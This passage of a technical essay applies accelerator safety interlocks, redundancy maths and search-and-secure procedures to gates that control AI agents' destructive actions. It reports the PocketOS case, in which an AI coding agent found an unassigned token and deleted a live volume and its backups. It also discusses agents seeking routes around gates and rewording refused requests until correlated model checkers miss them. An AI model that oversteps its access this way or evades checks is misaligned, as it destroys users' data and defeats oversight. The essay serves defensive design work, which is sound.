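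Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The distinction makes no difference to an interlock engineer, because a key the agent can find works as well as one it was given.

**What the service required.** A valid token and the volume's identifier were enough, with no confirmation step.

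Crane cites Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore itself was three months old. The next morning, car-rental companies that used PocketOS had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. It later recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it would be able to.

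Several kinds of separation would have stopped the deletion or reduced the damage.

| Separation | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent confined to a computer with only the staging files | Stops it, because the agent never finds the token | Someone stores a powerful token among the staging files |
| Token limited to the staging environment | Stops it, because Railway rejects the request for a live volume | A second, broader token within reach |
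| Approval on a separate device | Stops it unless a person approves | A person who approves without checking |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Leaves time to undo it | Nobody notices, or the agent's token can shorten the delay |
| Backups under another account | Does not stop it, but allows a quick recovery | Credentials for that account on the same computer |

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One suggestion, typing the volume's name, would not work because an agent can do that too. Another, approval by text message, is close to SLAC's hardwired enable because the second signal comes by a route the agent cannot access. Approval by email would work only if the agent could not read the inbox.

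Railway chose the delay and announced it in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) a week after the accident. The change protects every customer, including those who leave tokens in the wrong place. But the broad token remains as powerful as before for any action without an undo period.

### A test of independence

These cases suggest treating a gate as independent if it shares no process, credential, host or editable file with the agent, and if the agent can read its status but not write to it.

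A process is a running program with its own memory. A plugin that runs inside the agent's process shares that memory, so another part of the program can change a value the plugin relies on. The Yakima check failed this way.

The credential condition has two parts. The agent must not hold a credential that the service would accept directly, because it could then bypass the gate, and it must not have access to the gate's administrator login. PocketOS would have failed the first part even with an excellent gate, because Railway accepted the token from anyone who had it.

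Running the gate as a separate process on the agent's computer is better than running it as a plugin, but an agent that gains administrator rights on that computer can stop or replace the gate. Containers isolate programs from one another on one machine, but they share the core of that machine's operating system, so they protect the gate less than a second machine does.

The gate's editable files are easy to overlook, including its rules, its source code and the scripts that install it. A coding agent often has permission to change a company's code, and many companies install approved changes automatically. If the gate's rules are stored with the rest of the code, the agent could weaken them in an ordinary update that nobody reads closely. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes running the checking component in its own process and compiling its rules into the program, so that the agent has no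 rule file to edit. The company still has to protect the program's source code.

An agent that can read the gate's status can tell the user that deletions are locked instead of trying one method after another. LCLS likewise lets its control system display the state of the safety controllers. The agent must also be able to submit requests, but a request should not affect the gate's rules or the facts the gate uses to decide. A gate that relies on the agent's own statement that a database belongs to staging does not meet this requirement.

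An engineer can run most of this test without the model. They log in with the agent's account and, using every credential they can find, try to stop the gate, edit its rules and delete a dummy live database directly. Every attempt should fail. This is better evidence than watching the agent behave well for a week, because it shows what the agent could do if it misbehaved.

### Finding another route

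SLAC's rule applies to AI agents with little change. An agent may request an action and see whether the gate allows it, but the gate applies its own rules and holds its own credential. This separation is also easier to set up than an accelerator's, because a company can often create a second account or a small server in an afternoon.

The comparison with accelerators is weaker here because an AI agent may look for a way around an obstacle. A faulty control program at SLAC might send the wrong command, but it does not search for another way to turn on the beam. The PocketOS agent met an obstacle and, in Crane's account, went looking for a token. A company therefore has to separate the gate from everything the agent can reach, including old files and forgotten accounts that nobody meant it to use.

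The gate's information is also harder to keep separate. A PPS has its own door switches, so it does not rely on the control computer to detect an open door. An action gate usually relies on company records to determine whether a database is live, and agents may help maintain those same records.

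## Redundant channels and failure rates

An interlock that shares nothing with the control system can still fail, and the failure can go unnoticed for months because on most days nobody opens the door it guards. Engineers therefore add a second channel and test both, and they can calculate how much each measure helps with fairly simple formulas.

### Failures that nobody notices

Many faults are easy to notice. A blown fuse, for example, stops the beam. A dangerous failure leaves the interlock unable to act. Self-checks, such as the pulse patterns in the door circuits at SLAC's X-ray laser, catch some of these failures. The rest, called dangerous undetected failures, last until someone tests the interlock or needs it. A door switch that sticks closed is a typical example.

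Technicians run proof tests to look for such failures. They create a condition that should trip the interlock, for instance by opening a door, and check that the hazard shuts off. SLAC does this every year for most of its PPS, according to Tao. In normal running, a fault in one of SLAC's two chains makes both chains switch off. During a test, staff disable that link so that a healthy chain can't hide a faulty one. In *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, Carrone also advises testing every path through redundant parts, but warns that very frequent tests give people more chances to make mistakes.

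How likely is the interlock to be broken when someone needs it? Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive an answer from two assumptions. Dangerous undetected failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a proof test every T hours finds and repairs them all. The probability that a channel has failed by time t after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

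PFD ≈ λT/2

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any time the interlock has to act. It is also the share of time that the channel spends broken without anyone knowing. A channel with one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours) has a PFD of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 38 hours of hidden failure per year when averaged over many such channels.

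The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Carrone lists the limits:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A level applies to the whole function, and the failure probabilities of the sensor, logic and final element roughly add up. If the channel in the example were only a door switch, it would account for almost half of the failure probability that level 2 allows, and the controller and stopper would add to that.

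### How much a second channel helps

If either of two channels can trip the beam, the protection fails only when both have failed. If their failures were independent, the probability that both have failed at time t would be (λt)², and its average over the interval would be (λT)²/3. In the example, that average would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times lower than with one channel.

Real channels share some of their troubles. One flood can soak both, and one technician can miscalibrate both in an afternoon. A fault that disables several supposedly independent channels is a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is to assume that a share β of dangerous failures strikes both channels together:

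PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5%, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, and common causes account for roughly nine tenths of it. The second channel still improves the protection a lot, by a factor of about 18, but the pair reaches only level 3. It would reach level 4 if the channels failed independently.

In this model a third channel helps very little, because the second term, for common-cause failures, stays the same. Tao, Carrone and colleagues, in *Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Verification for SLAC Radiation Safety System*, use a refined version that gives some credit for extra channels, since fewer common causes affect all of them. It reduces the common-cause term to half its two-channel value for three channels and to 0.3 of that value for four, which matters for SLAC's triple and quadruple stoppers. In the example, a third channel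 would reduce the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Testing two channels every six months would reduce it almost as much.

The value of β is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers usually take it from a scoring checklist, because one site rarely sees enough double failures to measure it. Doing the calculation can still lead engineers to look for parts that the channels share. Tao and colleagues analysed the interlock on a SLAC substation that feeds the klystrons' power supplies, and found that although it had two chains, it was vulnerable to a loss of control power. They suggested a monitor to warn operators when that power fails.

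### The jumper at Oak Ridge

The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee fires protons at a target to release neutrons for experiments. In 2013, one misplaced piece of metal disabled both channels in part of its PPS. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Discovery of Non-Operable Safety System during Testing* (2013) traces the fault to an attempt to make the system more reliable.

In November 2011, an engineer requested extra modules to give the PPS controllers redundant power supplies. Technicians installed them on maintenance days, and on 2 April 2013 they installed the modules for the high-energy beam tunnel. This segment of the PPS has two controllers, A and B, which the laboratory's safety documents required to remain separate systems. But the new modules for A and B were mounted on the same rail and shared a ground connection.

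The installation needed a jumper, a small metal bridge between terminals, to connect the power supplies' common terminals to ground. The installer misplaced it, leaving a very small gap. Without the ground connection, the voltages floated and the output signals of both controllers froze. The segment for the linear accelerator kept receiving the same signals whatever happened in the beam tunnel.

The gap was hard to see, and the rail was only about half a metre above the floor. The post-installation test instructions called for a check that the power returns were tied to ground, but did not say how to do it. The tester set a multimeter to measure resistance and listened for its buzzer without looking at the display. About 16 volts were floating on the system, enough to make the meter buzz anyway. A voltage measurement would have exposed the fault. The laboratory also concluded that staff should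 have tested whether the modified system still worked before returning it to service.

An earlier review might have caught the shared ground. The laboratory's rules let staff grade changes by importance, and staff had graded this one "1C", too low for the scrutiny it needed.

On the morning of 31 July, technicians were testing another part of the protection, the interlocks on the enclosures around the scientific instruments. They tripped the interlock at one enclosure to check that the beam injector at the other end of the accelerator would switch off, but it didn't. Limited beam operation had already begun after a maintenance period, but locked doors and barriers were in place and nobody was hurt.

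The fault had lasted 120 days, less than the six months that a hidden failure lasts on average under yearly testing. The test's coverage mattered more than its timing, because the frozen signals ran between two segments and a test within one segment could have missed them. By 9 August the laboratory had repaired and recertified the whole PPS, written a test for the signals between segments and abolished the lower grades for such changes. Removing the shared ground required a separate redesign.

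### The slammed door at Brookhaven

Jefferson Lab's *Damage to Personnel Protection System Door Switches Caused by Over-Use* summarises a fault that occurred half a year later at Brookhaven National Laboratory and affected only one channel. On 19 January 2014, staff were preparing to resume commissioning an accelerator when a worker accidentally pressed a button on a gate and tripped the PPS. During the reset, they found that chain A's switches on one access door were stuck in the "door closed" position, so chain A would have reported the door shut even if it was wide open.

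The door's switches had often lost contact during operation and tripped the system, so people got used to slamming the door. Someone had also added shims, thin pieces of packing, to make sure the switches engaged. Repeated slamming drove the shims against the switches' moving parts and broke them.

The door's magnetic lock had dual controls, so the safety function survived. Brookhaven still kept the machine off until staff understood the fault. This failure belonged to the independent (1 − β) share, and redundancy worked as the designers had intended. But slamming the door would also have jolted any switches that the other chain had there. After a few more months, both chains might have failed, which would have put the fault in the common-cause (β) share. Staff found the fault through an accidental trip, and the next proof test could have been some way off.

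### Software faults don't arrive at random

The formulas suit parts that wear out. A spring weakens or a contact corrodes at an unpredictable time, so two identical switches are unlikely to fail in the same week. Software doesn't wear out, but it can have systematic faults, meaning faults that are in the program from the start. These appear whenever an input triggers them, so two identical copies of a program will fail on the same input.

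Carrone's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up 39 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two navigation computers with identical hardware and software, one active and one backup. A program reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a number that was too large for a 16-bit format, and the active computer shut down. The backup had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer could not switch to it, and β for this fault was 100%.

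So nobody can look up a failure rate for a program and put it into λT/2. Carrone adds that testing can't prove that a program has no faults, and that establishing high confidence in its reliability by testing would take impractically long. IEC 61508 therefore uses the safety integrity level differently for software, to set how rigorously people must specify, write, review and test the program. Carrone concedes that even a careful process doesn't prove that the program meets the numerical target.

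IEC 61508's treatment of AI software is changing. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. A draft of that edition's first part from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes. Under the draft, the standard applies directly to class I, roughly the AI that engineers can check with established methods. It applies to class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the second part, lists new requirements on common-cause failures.

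An action gate for AI agents will have both kinds of fault. A second server helps if the first runs out of memory, but if the rules omit a dangerous command, a second server with the same rules will also allow it.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Some designs have a second AI model judge each dangerous call before it goes through. If one checker isn't reliable enough, the obvious fix is to add another and let either one block the call.

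Suppose each checker misses 5% of dangerous calls. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is one call in 400. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker. With ρ at 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or one call in 38. The second checker then fails on more than half of the calls that got past the first. When p is small, ρ plays almost the same role as β, and 0.5 is ten times the value in the hardware example.

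Measurements suggest such correlations are realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and warned of correlated failures if people rely on models to oversee other models.

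Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express what a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues use

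effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the small models' results, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on that set of questions, so shared difficulty does not seem to explain most of it. Using different suppliers did not help much. Across all six leading models in the study, those from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other. The study does not identify the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

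The table applies the correlations from Hossain and colleagues to two checkers that each miss 5%.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation of errors | Dangerous calls that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| One leading model, one small open-weight model | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Two judges built from small open-weight models | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 2.9% |

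These figures are only a guide, because choosing the better response is a different task from recognising a dangerous deletion. The second row is also too optimistic. The small models in the study were right only about two thirds of the time, so a real small model would probably miss far more than 5%. Still, the last row suggests that adding a second leading model removes less than half of the misses, compared with 95% if the two models' errors were independent.

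A second channel is better if it works differently from the first. *IEC 61508 Safety Requirements Specification Document for PSS0* (2018), a draft from the European Spallation Source in Sweden, puts a magnetic switch and a mechanical switch on the same gate, so slamming the gate may break one but not the other. For an agent, the equivalent is a fixed rule alongside a model, because the agent can't persuade a rule to make an exception. The two can still fail together if they rely on the same information. If both use a company register that wrongly lists a live database as a test copy, both will let the agent delete it.

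### When a model writes the gate

A company may well ask a coding agent to write its gate, perhaps in several versions that vote. Engineers have tried this with human programmers and called it N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

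Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the agents the original specification, using 69 combinations of software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

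A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Voting seems to have worked almost perfectly except when two of the three programs shared a bug, in which case it didn't help.

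Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

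The problem is worse if one model does every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a process in which the same family of models writes software, defends it and tests it. If a flaw introduced at the first stage falls in the family's blind spot, neither later stage catches it. For example, a model that associates destructive commands mainly with databases might write a gate that checks database commands but not commands that delete storage volumes. Its tests would then omit storage volumes too, and an agent running on the same model might not treat deleting one as dangerous. A list of forbidden actions that people have compiled from real accidents is a useful check because it comes from outside the model.

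### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Under IEC 61508, probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits an interlock that is needed about once a year or less. The ESS specification uses both PFD and an hourly failure rate for one high-voltage enclosure. The designers expected someone to open the gate with the voltage on about once a year, so they rated the interlock for that case per demand, at 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. A second interlock stops an operator from switching on the voltage while the access key is out. The designers assumed 248 working days a year and one mistake per hundred operations, which gives 2.48 demands a year, so they rated this interlock per hour, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

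When demands are rare, a proof test will probably find a failure before anyone needs the interlock. When they are frequent, the next dangerous call arrives long before the next test, so harm starts about as often as the gate fails. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, give the rate of dangerous failures as roughly λ for one channel and, for two,

rate ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

With the earlier numbers, that is 10⁻⁶ per hour for one channel and 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ for two. Common causes again dominate.

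Most of the calls that reach an agent's gate are harmless and don't count as demands, but a busy company could easily produce more than one dangerous call a year. Suppose a single-channel gate has to stop 1,000 dangerous calls a year. Multiplying by the PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³ gives an average of 4.4 missed calls a year, but this is misleading because the misses would come in clusters. With one failure per million hours, the gate would typically work for about a century and then let through some 500 dangerous calls before the yearly test.

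Frequent demands also make detected failures dangerous. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, a repair takes 24 hours and a demand comes once a week, so the chance of a demand during the repair is 14%. If dangerous calls came every hour, a demand during the repair would be almost certain. A gate that detects its own fault therefore has to refuse every call until someone fixes it.

A low failure rate is harder to reach with a model that judges calls, because it can miss a dangerous call while working normally. Its failure rate is the number of dangerous calls per hour times the share it misses. If a company's agents together propose one dangerous call every ten hours and a pair of checkers misses 2.6% of them, one gets through about every 16 days, or 2.6 × 10⁻³ per hour. That is about 260 times the upper limit for level 1. Even if the checkers were fully independent, the rate would be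 25 times the limit. The company would do better to remove the tools that make most of those calls possible.

### Testing a gate from end to end

The proof test carries over well and is easier to run in software. Every hour, a script can send, through the same path as the agent, a forbidden request to delete a dummy database. It should then check at the service that the database still exists, because a log entry that reads "refused" may be no better than the buzzer at Oak Ridge. Cutting the test interval T from a year to an hour reduces λT/2 from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

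That figure covers only failures in which the gate stops working. Tests won't reveal a gap in the rules unless they include the missing case. To show with 95% confidence that a model-based checker misses fewer than one dangerous call in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 varied test calls with no misses, and those calls have to resemble the ones agents will really make.

The failure rate carries over badly to AI agents because the formulas assume that failures and demands on the interlock are independent. That is reasonable for a corroded switch and a person who happens to open that door, but an agent that keeps rewording a refused request is more likely to find a wording that both checkers miss. That wording may then work again the next day, and for every other agent behind the same gate.

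## Search-and-secure procedures and key control

Someone can still be inside an accelerator tunnel when its door is closed, so even an interlock that never failed could let the beam come on while they are there. Laboratories guard against this with a procedure called "search and secure", in which people walk through the area, confirm that it is empty and lock it so that it stays empty until the beam is on.

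### A search at SLAC

SLAC's 1996 safety document describes a search of a typical enclosure, which has an outer door and an inner gate at one end and another gate at the far end. The control-room operator first announces over the loudspeakers that a search is about to start and that people should prepare to leave. The operator then switches the area to Controlled Access, a state in which the beam and any exposed electrical hazards are off. After logging the entry, the operator releases one key for each searcher from the key bank, a rack near the door. A searcher turns a key in a box at the door while the operator releases the latch, so a normal entry takes both of them.

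The searchers close the outer door behind them but leave the inner gate open, because the switches on the open gate also hold the beam off. The operator checks on a television screen that everyone who enters has a key. One searcher walks to the far end, checks that the gate there is closed and presses the Search Preset button. The searchers then work their way back to the entrance, checking that nobody is on the far side of the beam line. They close the inner gate, leave through the outer door and return their keys.

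To complete the search, a searcher presses a Search Reset button outside the door at the same moment the operator presses one in the control room. SLAC requires both so the operator stays aware that somebody has searched the area.

The operator can now start the warning. For two minutes a siren alternates with a recorded voice, and the tunnel lights flash between bright and dim. The recording tells anyone still inside to press the nearest emergency-off button. These buttons are large and clearly labelled, and each has a red light. The logic gives the permits for removing the beam stoppers only after the warning ends.

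### How the buttons force a route

The preset button is at the far end so that a searcher has to walk the whole length of the enclosure. The relay logic accepts the button only while a key is missing from the bank and the inner gate is open, as they should be during a search. When the inner gate closes, a timer starts, and the searchers have about two minutes to leave, return the keys and press the reset. If they take longer, the preset drops out and they have to search again. This limits the time between finding the area empty and locking it.

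Brookhaven's preliminary design for NSLS-II uses several "search boxes", placed so that the searcher has to see or visit every part of an area. Pressing a single button would show only that the searcher reached one place. The design divides the main ring into six sections, separated by gates, and requires a search of each. The warning lasts 20 to 30 seconds in a small experimental station and one to four minutes in the ring, presumably because people there have farther to walk.

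At SLAC, opening a door to a secured area shuts off the beam and cancels the search. Pressing an emergency button or taking a key from the bank also cancels the search, except when the operator has set the area for a planned visit. Each of these events drops the latch that holds the reset, which then drops the preset.

### Counting people and looking for them

A full search before every restart would waste a lot of beam time, so many SLAC enclosures have four access states.

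| State | Beam | Exposed electrical hazards | Who may be inside | What has to happen before the beam returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Access | May be on | May be on | Nobody | Search already complete |
| Restricted Access | Off | May be on | Nobody, except a test team with special keys | Test team out and the area back in No Access |
| Controlled Access | Off | Off | People whom the operator has logged in, each carrying a key | All keys back in the bank |
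| Permitted Access | Off | Off | Anyone | A full search |

Controlled Access suits short visits by a few people, because a typical key bank holds 8 or 16 keys. The beam cannot return until every key is back, and operators do not need to search the area again. Permitted Access suits longer work by larger groups, who come and go without keys.

Controlled Access relies on counting. If the area was empty after the last search, and everyone who has entered since has left, it must be empty now. Counting is quick, but it fails if one person slips in behind a key holder. Permitted Access relies on a search, which can find people nobody counted if the searcher looks properly. SLAC's search uses both methods, because the key bank also counts the searchers out.

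The NSLS-II design is stricter. Everyone who enters the ring on a controlled visit must take a key, and staff must still search the section before the beam returns. The search takes time after every visit, but it protects anyone who followed somebody else in without taking a key.

### The worker the sweep missed

Jefferson Lab had such a case at its free-electron laser, which uses an accelerated electron beam to make intense laser light for experiments in neighbouring rooms. The hazard in those rooms is the light, but the laboratory clears them with the same kind of search, which it calls a sweep. It reported the event to the Department of Energy as a near miss in 2006 and published the lesson in June 2007 as *Ineffective Laser Lab Personnel Sweep (“Near Miss”)*.

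*Lessons Learned* (Mahoney, 2007), a talk to other accelerator laboratories, describes the sequence of events. Operators had cancelled the sweep of one room so that laser staff could go in and adjust something. An experimenter followed the staff in to get to a computer. After the staff left, an operator entered, did a minimal sweep and missed the experimenter, who had not heard the sweep alert. The laser safety system dated from when the room was empty, and an obstruction had appeared since the laboratory first approved the experiment's layout.

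The experimenter did hear the later warning that the laser was about to start, but the exit button did not unlock the door. Its designers had intended it for a sweeper leaving at the end of a search and had not planned for an emergency exit. The laser came on, and the experimenter flicked the room lights on and off until an operator noticed and pressed the crash button, which stopped the laser and released the door. The laser had been on for less than a minute, and nobody was exposed to its light or hurt.

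So the warning reached the right person, who had no obvious way to act on it. Jefferson Lab had not required training specific to that room, and Mahoney says some people do not like to hit a crash switch they weren't trained to use.

The laboratory redesigned the safety system. Each room now has two to four sweep buttons, which the sweeper must press in a programmed pattern, and each walk-in hutch has one. Two people now do the sweep, after a preliminary sweep. Recorded announcements play when the sweep begins and again 30 seconds before the light arrives. Pressing the exit button after a sweep now shuts the laser down. A badge reader checks that people have had the right training, and one person is responsible for all laser operations. Even so, Jefferson Lab warns that buttons can make a sweeper slow down and cover the area, but don't replace a diligent search.

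Searchers also change their route when something is in the way. HERMES III, an accelerator at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, fires in single shots. On 28 June 2016, staff returning after a shot found a six-inch-thick steel shield door open. Sandia's *HERMES Access Control* (2016) explains that the normal search route passed through a courtyard where high-voltage equipment had been set up for an experiment, so the searchers had taken another route throughout that series of shots to avoid it. The investigators noted that "the intent of the procedure was followed, but not the steps."

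The door had no interlock of its own because it stood between two gates that did. Nobody was exposed. The operator who did the search believed the door had been closed but could not be certain. Sandia decided to connect the door to the interlock and to have a second person check the doors after each search. The people doing the search and the check would also carry the power key for the control console, so nobody could fire the machine while they were inside.

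### Restarting equipment near people

If an agent running a warehouse is about to restart a conveyor after workers have cleared a jam, almost all of the accelerator procedure still applies. SLAC already uses the procedure for electrical hazards, and requires a full search after Permitted Access before magnets with exposed terminals can be turned back on.

A person should do the search and press the buttons, and the buttons should connect directly to the conveyor's interlock, not through the agent's software. The agent can make the announcement and ask for the restart. It might also use cameras to spot somebody the searcher missed, but an empty picture shows only that the part of the room in view is empty.

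If the agent sends its restart request during the search and the software queues it, the conveyor could start as soon as someone presses the last button. The gate should discard any request that arrives before the search and the warning are complete. The warning also has to keep its full length however quickly the agent works, because people need that time to react.

For a small repair team, accounting for each worker with a padlock may work better than searching the area. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch that isolates the power, and the power stays off until every padlock is removed. Sandia adopted this for its searchers, who would add their own locks to those on the high-voltage equipment and then walk the normal route through the courtyard. An AI agent can't physically remove a padlock, so this protection doesn't depend on the agent's software.

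### Searching a database before deleting it

When an agent asks to delete a database, the people at risk are those who depend on the data. The equivalent of a search must check for live users, services that depend on the database, and backups that may not work.

Live users are the easiest to find, because a database server can list its open connections. But a payroll program that runs once a month will not be on that list most days, so the gate has to check access logs that go back further than the longest business cycle. Dependent services may appear in configuration files, scheduled jobs or other databases that copy data from the database.

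Backups need testing, because a file labelled "backup" may be useless. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites the programme director, who blamed a failed backup system. The editors had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the accident to "the human factor" and not to AI. Restoring a file from the backup beforehand would probably have revealed that the backup system didn't work.

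According to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data. The agent later wrote that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments and had not read Railway's documentation on this. Any sensible search route would have included both checks.

A gate can force that route much as the buttons in a tunnel do. It can require a separate service to restore the latest backup under another account and report how many records came back, rather than rely on the agent's answer about whether a backup exists. The results should also expire after a short time, as SLAC's preset does.

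A warning period is useful here too. Before deleting the database, the company can cut off access to it for a while, so that any service the search missed stops working and somebody complains. Engineers call this a scream test. Two minutes is enough in a tunnel because anyone inside can hear the siren, but the database cut-off has to last longer than the longest gap between uses, since a monthly payroll program won't fail until its next run.

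### The gap between check and use

A search result can become outdated before anyone acts on it. For example, a new service might connect to the database a second after the gate has found no users. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A locked accelerator tunnel largely avoids it because nobody can enter between the search and the start of the beam without tripping an interlock.

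Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the problem in a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for agents in *Mind the Gap*. Of 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, they judged that 56 contained a possible gap, where one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. In their tests, the gap between such calls averaged 1.77 seconds, largely because the model was interpreting the first result before making the next call. Combining the two calls into one tool cut the gap to 0.08 seconds. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

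Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. They count a case as vulnerable if

state at check ≠ state at use, and target(action, state at check) ≠ target(action, state at use)

where the target is the button or value that the action refers to. The second condition matters because most changes on a web page are harmless. In one test, an agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 when it clicked. In another, a subscription pop-up appeared exactly where the agent was about to click. All ten agents failed at least one type of test. Agents that selected a button by its identity often coped when the layout moved, but this did not help when the price changed. These two papers are the only ones on the problem listed in a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization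 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

A simple formula shows how much the length of the gap matters. If relevant changes happen at random at an average rate of μ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length w is

P = 1 − e^(−μw) ≈ μw

where the approximation holds for short gaps. For a database that gains a new user about once a day, a gap of 1.77 seconds gives a chance of about 1 in 49,000, and 0.08 seconds about 1 in a million. But if a person takes three hours to approve the deletion, the chance rises to 12%. Human approval may therefore be the largest source of the gap, and the gate should repeat its checks after the approval arrives. The formula doesn't cover an opponent who times the change, as the test pages did.

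A gap of this kind caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025, with no AI agent involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that updates the network addresses of the DynamoDB database service by applying successive plans. Several copies run at once, and each checks before it starts that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

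One copy ran into long delays after making this check. Meanwhile a second copy applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one because its check was out of date. The second copy then deleted plans that were many generations old, relying on their age rather than on whether they were in use, and so deleted the plan that was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The service was disrupted for nearly three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

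The best remedy is to make the check and the action a single step that nothing can interrupt, which programmers call an atomic operation. A browser agent cannot do this because it cannot freeze someone else's web page. Jiang and colleagues' software checked for changes just before each click, which shortened the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but did not close it. A database service can do better because it controls its own data. It could give each database a version number that rises whenever a user or dependent service is added, and accept a command such as "delete this database only if its version is still 41".

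### Locks that expire

The gate often can't search and delete in a single step, for instance when it has to gather facts from five different services. It then needs a lock that keeps new users out from the start of the search until the deletion, as the closed doors do in an accelerator tunnel.

A tunnel key does not expire, so if a worker takes one home, the beam stays off until somebody resolves the problem. Software engineers usually avoid locks like this because a program that crashed while holding one would block other programs indefinitely. They add a time limit, which turns the lock into a lease. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes how this can go wrong. A program obtains a lease and then pauses, perhaps while the computer reclaims unused memory. The lease expires during the pause, but the program resumes as if it still held the lock. According to the documentation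 for etcd, a widely used store for configuration data, leases also depend on the clocks of the computers involved and can expire when they should not.

The usual remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program obtains the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, a company that makes data-sharing software, the first program receives the number 1, then pauses for so long that it loses the lock. A second program obtains the lock, receives the number 2 and sends it to the service both programs use. When the first program resumes and sends a request with the number 1, the service rejects it. This works only if the service checks the numbers, and only after it has received the higher one.

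When a lease expires before a deletion, the right response depends on who held it. If the gate held the lease to keep new users out, it should abandon the deletion and search again. A live service might also hold a lease on the database, as a worker inside a tunnel holds a key. If that lease expires, the service may have finished its work or may only have lost its network connection. The gate should not treat the expiry as permission to delete the database, just as an operator should not turn on the beam because a worker has not called in for a while.

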